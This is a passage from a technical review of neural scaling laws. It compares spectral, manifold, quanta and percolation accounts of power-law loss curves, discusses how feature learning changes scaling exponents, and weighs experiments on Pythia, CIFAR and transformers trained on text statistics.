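In all these models the features are fixed before training, while real networks learn theirs. Maloney and colleagues conjectured that this difference is not essential, since their model produces both the power law and the plateau without feature learning. This is a good argument that fixed features can produce scaling laws, but it doesn't show that learning the features would leave the exponents unchanged. They left that question open and proposed adding terms quadratic in the trained weights to the model. Such terms would break the symmetry between N and n and might produce unequal exponents like those of Kaplan and colleagues.

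Experiments suggest that feature learning changes the scaling exponents. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), a random-feature model captured the scaling of linearized networks, but networks that learned features had substantially different exponents for loss against compute, and their kernels kept changing throughout training.

To explain the difference, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) lets the features of such a model change during training. The initial features are random combinations of the eigenmodes of the infinite-width NTK, and gradient descent trains both the combinations and the final layer. With fixed features and ample parameters, the loss falls with training time t as t^(-s), where s = (a − 1)/b. With learned features, the exponent stays at s if s is above 1 but rises to 2s/(1 + s) if s is below 1.

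The larger exponent follows from a consistency condition. Suppose the loss falls as t^(-χ). In their solution the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), which speeds up the learning of every mode, so the modes learned by time t are those with λ_k·t^(2−χ) above about 1. The remaining modes leave a loss of order t^(-s(2−χ)). This must equal t^(-χ), so χ = s(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2s/(1 + s).

When s is below 1, the target has an infinite norm ‖f‖, and the kernel keeps growing as the network fits it. Bordelon and colleagues call such tasks hard and report that real datasets typically belong to this class. The random-feature model's data always belong to it, because a = b = 1 + α gives s = α/(1 + α), which is below 1. With α = 1, feature learning raises the time exponent from 1/2 to 2/3, so halving the loss takes about 2.8 times as much training time instead of 4 times. If compute is proportional to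 N times t and is divided optimally between them, halving the loss takes about 5.7 times as much compute instead of 8 times.

The loss after long training still falls as N^(-α) on these data, so the exponent for the number of parameters does not change, which seems to favour the conjecture. But this result comes partly from the model's training rule, which confines the learned features to combinations of the N initial ones because otherwise even a single feature could learn the whole target. Networks may not obey this restriction.

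Bordelon and colleagues tested the time exponents on nonlinear networks. The predictions closely matched results for four-layer networks learning functions on a circle and for networks trained on a million synthetic MNIST-style digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss of convolutional networks fell at the predicted rate at first, then faster. The theory therefore captures only part of the benefit of feature learning on natural images.

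A power-law spectrum can still shape the loss curve when the features are nonlinear and trained. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2024) studied a network that learns its hidden weights from the outputs of another network of the same form, using each example once. When all input directions have equal variance, the error drops quickly, stays on a plateau until the hidden units specialize, and then decays exponentially. With a power-law spectrum, the final decay follows a power law instead. In an example with two hidden units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shortened and then disappeared as the number of distinct eigenvalues increased.

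Training can also change the spectrum. Paquette and colleagues measured the spectra of CIFAR-10 images inside three kinds of network and found them close to a power law in every layer, before and after training. In random fully connected networks the spectrum became flatter with each layer, but after training the last layer had exponents of 1.40 to 1.53, compared with 1.35 for the images. Feature learning therefore appears to preserve the power-law form but shift b, so a covariance measured on raw data may not give the exponent that applies to the trained network.

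Kramp and colleagues cite 2026 work by Coppola, Helias and Ringel as showing that the kernel limit may capture the universal behaviour of networks when data are plentiful. If so, feature learning could affect the early part of a learning curve without changing its eventual exponent.

Scaling laws that arise without a power-law input spectrum are the hardest for a purely spectral account to explain. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives every input direction the same variance and puts the power law only in the target, whose squared coefficients fall as k^(-a). One of the networks it studies multiplies each input coordinate by two trained weights and sums the results. This network can represent only linear functions, but training it with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is equivalent to LASSO, a regression method that keeps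 a few large coefficients and sets many others to zero.

When labels are noisy and weight decay is well chosen, the network's excess error falls as n^(-(a−1)/a), up to logarithmic factors. A second network, which squares weighted sums of its inputs, follows the same law with n divided by the input dimension. Defilippis and colleagues derived these rates from equations proved only in a narrower regime, but simulations matched the rates across the range they tested.

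Ridgeless linear regression on the raw inputs treats all directions alike. With 10,000 inputs, 100 examples and a = 2, it still has 99% of its initial error, by the formula 1 − n/N above. For the network that learns which inputs matter, the scaling factor n^(-1/2) is 0.1.

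## Do the spectral results favour discrete skills or smooth approximation?

The spectral results favour neither discrete skills nor smooth approximation. The loss formulas depend only on the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, and both can follow power laws under either account. Distinguishing the accounts requires evidence about what the modes are or how individual predictions improve.

### How a smooth manifold produces a power law

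The manifold account has a direct mathematical link to the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues use a result that goes back to Hermann Weyl in 1912, which bounds the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel by the dimension of the space. On a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of a kernel with t continuous derivatives fall at least as fast as

k^(-(1+t/d))

On a d-dimensional torus, for example, the weight of a kernel with t derivatives must fall at least as fast as w^(-(d+t)) at frequency w. A wave of frequency w has a rank k of about w^d, so the weight falls at least as fast as k^(-(1+t/d)).

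The theorem sets only a minimum rate of decay. Bahri and colleagues assume that the spectra of generic kernels decay at this minimum rate, so b = 1 + t/d. In their linear model, as in the random-feature model, the loss exponent is then b − 1 = t/d, so doubling the dimension halves it.

Their experiments support this only in part. When they trained networks on the outputs of a teacher network and varied the number of inputs, the exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image datasets, the relation was less clear. In another experiment, merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it substantially. They suggest that networks mostly learn the input surface, whatever the task. However, merging related classes may leave the target exponent roughly the same, so the experiment does not distinguish between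 the two explanations.

Spigler and colleagues measured effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the observed exponents of 0.4 and 0.1 require targets with only about three and two derivatives, which makes the manifold account more plausible. But dimension cannot be the whole explanation, because dimension alone would make the exponents differ by a factor of 2.3, the ratio of the dimensions, and they differ by a factor of about 4.

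### A power law without a manifold

A power-law spectrum does not in turn imply a smooth manifold. Maloney and colleagues simulated data with M independent Gaussian latent features whose variances followed a power law, then estimated the intrinsic dimension from how the distance between nearest neighbours shrank as they added points. The estimate was about 12/α, regardless of M.

With α = 1 and M = 3,000, such data look 12-dimensional at practical sample sizes because their variance is concentrated in the top directions. But the independent Gaussian variables fill all 3,000 dimensions, so with enough points the distances would have to shrink as n^(-1/3000). A low measured dimension therefore does not prove that data lie on a low-dimensional manifold either.

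Test error also does not always follow a smooth power law over the relevant range when the data lie on a smooth manifold. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the error of kernel regression falls in steps as the dataset grows.

### Quanta and modes leave the same tail

The loss from unlearned quanta is the sum of the use frequencies p_k over k > K, and the error from unlearned modes is the sum of q_k² over the same range. When p_k and q_k² both fall as k^(-(1+α)), the sums are the same, so the total loss curve cannot show whether quanta or modes produced it.

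The two accounts can also give the same growth of K with data. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if at least τ training examples use it. Kernel regression with a fixed ridge r has a similar threshold once n is large. The table compares them for a = b = 1 + α.

| | Kernel regression with a fixed ridge | Quanta |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of item k | λ_k ~ k^(-(1+α)) | p_k ~ k^(-(1+α)) |
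| Learned when | nλ_k > r | np_k > τ |
| Items learned from n examples | about (n/r)^(1/(1+α)) | about (n/τ)^(1/(1+α)) |
| Remaining loss | n^(-α/(1+α)) | n^(-α/(1+α)) |

This match is a calculation from the formulas of Michaud and colleagues and of Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan. Neither paper states it.

In a simple case, the eigenmodes are the quanta. Suppose every input belongs to one of many subtasks, where subtask k has frequency p_k and all its inputs have the same answer, either +1 or −1. Let the kernel be 1 for two inputs from the same subtask and 0 otherwise. Each eigenmode is then non-zero on a single subtask, and its eigenvalue and squared target coefficient both equal p_k. After m examples of a subtask, ridge regression with penalty r predicts m/(m + r) times the right answer.

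Without a ridge, one example is enough to learn a subtask. But most new examples repeat common subtasks, so n examples still cover only about n^(1/(1+α)) subtasks, and the exponent stays at α/(1+α). The ridgeless kernel formula gives α instead because it relies on each example carrying information about many modes, so that n examples determine about n modes. This fails when each example concerns only one mode. With α = 1, halving the loss takes four times as much data if each example concerns one subtask, and twice as much if each carries information about many modes.

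The quanta model therefore predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured the opposite. From their parameter exponent of 0.076, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) lists two fits for the Chinchilla models. The original fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the quanta model predicts 0.25 for data. A later reanalysis gave 0.35 and 0.37, which is closer to the equal exponents of the random-feature model. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict their model.

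The accounts do differ in that a regression learns each mode gradually, while a network is supposed to learn each quantum all at once. Modes also depend on the kernel, so changing the kernel splits the same data into different patterns. A quantum is supposed to be a separate mechanism inside the network, such as one that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm.

### Evidence from individual predictions

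Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on data built to contain quanta. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks, and the answer was whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The k-th most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to k^(-1.4). The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents matched only roughly. For training steps, the model predicts 0.29, but they measured 0.45. The experiment shows that quanta can produce a scaling law, but it doesn't show that text contains quanta.

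Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, though they add that some of these drops could be chance variation between training runs. For most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. If the quanta account is right, predicting most tokens must depend on several quanta, but a smooth learning process would produce much the same pattern.

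To look for quanta directly, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters for each one. It then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, because predictions that rely on the same mechanism should depend on the same parameters. Many of the 400 groups were coherent, such as one in which the model continued a sequence of numbers.

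The Pythia models' scaling exponent, α = 0.083, implies that group sizes should fall with rank k as k^(-1.083). The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is a weak test because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, about three times the expected value, and the uncertainty is more than twice 0.083. The same method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4. Michaud and colleagues find the Pythia result encouraging, but they call the method neither very principled nor scalable.

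The groups are not evidence of discreteness either, because the clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests. The similarity matrix also closely resembles the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which uses unnormalized gradients of the output instead of normalized gradients of the loss. The coherent groups could therefore reflect structure in a kernel as easily as separate mechanisms.

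### One data distribution with both regimes

Brill proposes a model in which the data can give rise to either account. Possible inputs sit on a high-dimensional lattice, and a link joins two neighbours if the same function handles both. Links occur at random with probability p, and linked inputs form clusters, each with its own function to learn. Percolation theory describes how such clusters grow:

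- Below a critical value of p, all clusters are finite and separate, like quanta.
- At the critical value, their sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(-2), so α = 1, and each large cluster has intrinsic dimension 4.
- Above it, one cluster takes over most of the data, as in the manifold account.

Even when the clusters are separate, the model has to approximate a smooth function on each of them. With N_k degrees of freedom for cluster k, the error there falls as N_k^(-c/4), where c is 2 for piecewise-constant predictions and 4 for ReLU networks. When c/4 is greater than α, the number of clusters learned determines the loss, which scales as N^(-α). When c/4 is less than α, approximation error within the largest clusters dominates, and the loss scales as N^(-c/4). ReLU networks are on the boundary between these two cases,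 since c/4 = α = 1.

In this model, networks learn many quanta in parallel and each one gradually. That removes much of the observable difference between quanta and modes.

Brill tested the formulas at the critical point on simulated clusters, using a method based on nearest neighbours. Over 50 random seeds, the losses matched the predictions for both model size and data. However, the test was favourable because the method was given every point's cluster and the full map of links within it, so it did not have to discover the skills. The experiments included no neural networks and no data above the critical point.

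For language models, Brill predicts a data exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the Chinchilla reanalysis. Brill takes the gap to mean that more efficient learning is possible, but it could equally mean that text does not have this structure. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter counts as a degree of freedom, but about 0.39 if only the network's width counts. The measured value of 0.35 therefore cannot test the theory until someone establishes how parameters convert to degrees of freedom.

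### Do spectra set the exponents of language models?

The most successful prediction of language-model exponents so far does not use a ranked spectrum. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two statistics of text:

- The correlation between tokens that are ℓ positions apart falls as ℓ^(-η). They measure it by the largest singular value of the covariance matrix between the two positions.
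- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous ℓ tokens, approaches its floor as ℓ^(-γ).

With n training tokens, sampling noise in the correlations is about n^(-1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance ℓ* where ℓ*^(-η) equals this noise, which gives ℓ* ~ n^(1/(2η)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining loss comes from the context it cannot yet use:

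loss above the floor ~ ℓ*^(-γ) ~ n^(-γ/(2η))

For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, γ = 0.325 and η = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much data extends the usable context about 3.7 times and removes about 35% of the excess loss. For WikiText, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, and the learning curves agreed with the predicted exponents over most of the range they could fit.

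The formula has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but it does depend on trained models, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the losses of the model trained on the most data. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests γ is a property of the text. The tests reach only a few tens of tokens of usable context, far less than in the largest current models.

This is good evidence that data statistics can set an exponent, but it favours neither quanta nor manifolds. Like the kernel theory, the argument uses a threshold at which a signal becomes strong enough to learn, but it orders the signals by distance in the text instead of by eigenvalue. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to do worse because these models cannot quickly learn to use a long context.

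A second study, *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026), finds that real networks do move down a spectrum, toward smaller eigenvalues, as they learn. It tracks how a network's NTK changes during training by computing a weighted average of the eigenvalues, each taken as a share of their total. Each mode's weight is its share of the current error signal. If two modes hold 90% and 10% of the total and all of the error signal lies in the weaker one, the average is 0.1. The average can be computed from gradient sizes alone, without building the kernel matrix.

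This average fell during training and reached lower values in larger models, both for Llama 2 language models trained on short stories and for models that predict the next pixel of an image. Networks with frozen features stalled, while those that learned features increased their gradients and kept improving. These results fit the spectral picture better than fixed-kernel theory alone would suggest. But the measure is a single average over modes that keep changing, so it does not predict an exponent or show whether the modes are skills or waves.

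Power-law scaling on data without power laws is a problem for all of these accounts. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links. The walker moves to a random neighbour at each step, so it uses all links equally often. The average scaling exponents were still about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the curves better than exponentials, with squared errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

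The task amounts to learning a table of transition probabilities. If a method just counts transitions, its excess loss falls as 1/n because sampling noise averages out. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling, and it requires no structure in the data. But the transformers' data exponent was 0.75 rather than 1, so averaging explains only part of the result. The quanta model does not explain it either, because equally common transitions do not produce a power law in use frequencies.

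Power-law data could still matter for language despite this experiment, and a power-law spectrum might still develop in the network's activations. Barkeshli and colleagues trained on text from progressively simpler language models, down to one that uses only the previous token. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, while the parameter exponent changed steadily.

### Loss and capabilities

Bahri and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may depend on the data only through broad properties such as the spectrum or the intrinsic dimension. Even if they are right about the loss, we may learn little from these properties about what a model can do. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 5 bits on one token in a million. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits, too little to notice on a scaling curve even if the skill is very useful. A covariance matrix also leaves out most of what makes data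 meaningful. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as a set of photographs has the same spectrum but contains no objects to recognize.

Spectral theory gives an error for each mode as well as a total. If a task depends on known modes, the kernel formula predicts how many examples it needs, and these predictions held for networks learning artificial targets. In their work on quanta, Michaud and colleagues similarly suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Both proposals require a list of modes or quanta for a realistic task, which no one has for a large language model.

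Smooth learning can also produce sudden new abilities, so such jumps don't by themselves favour quanta. Brill cites work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who suggest that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Performance on a task that draws on many quanta can also improve smoothly, even if the network learns each one all at once.
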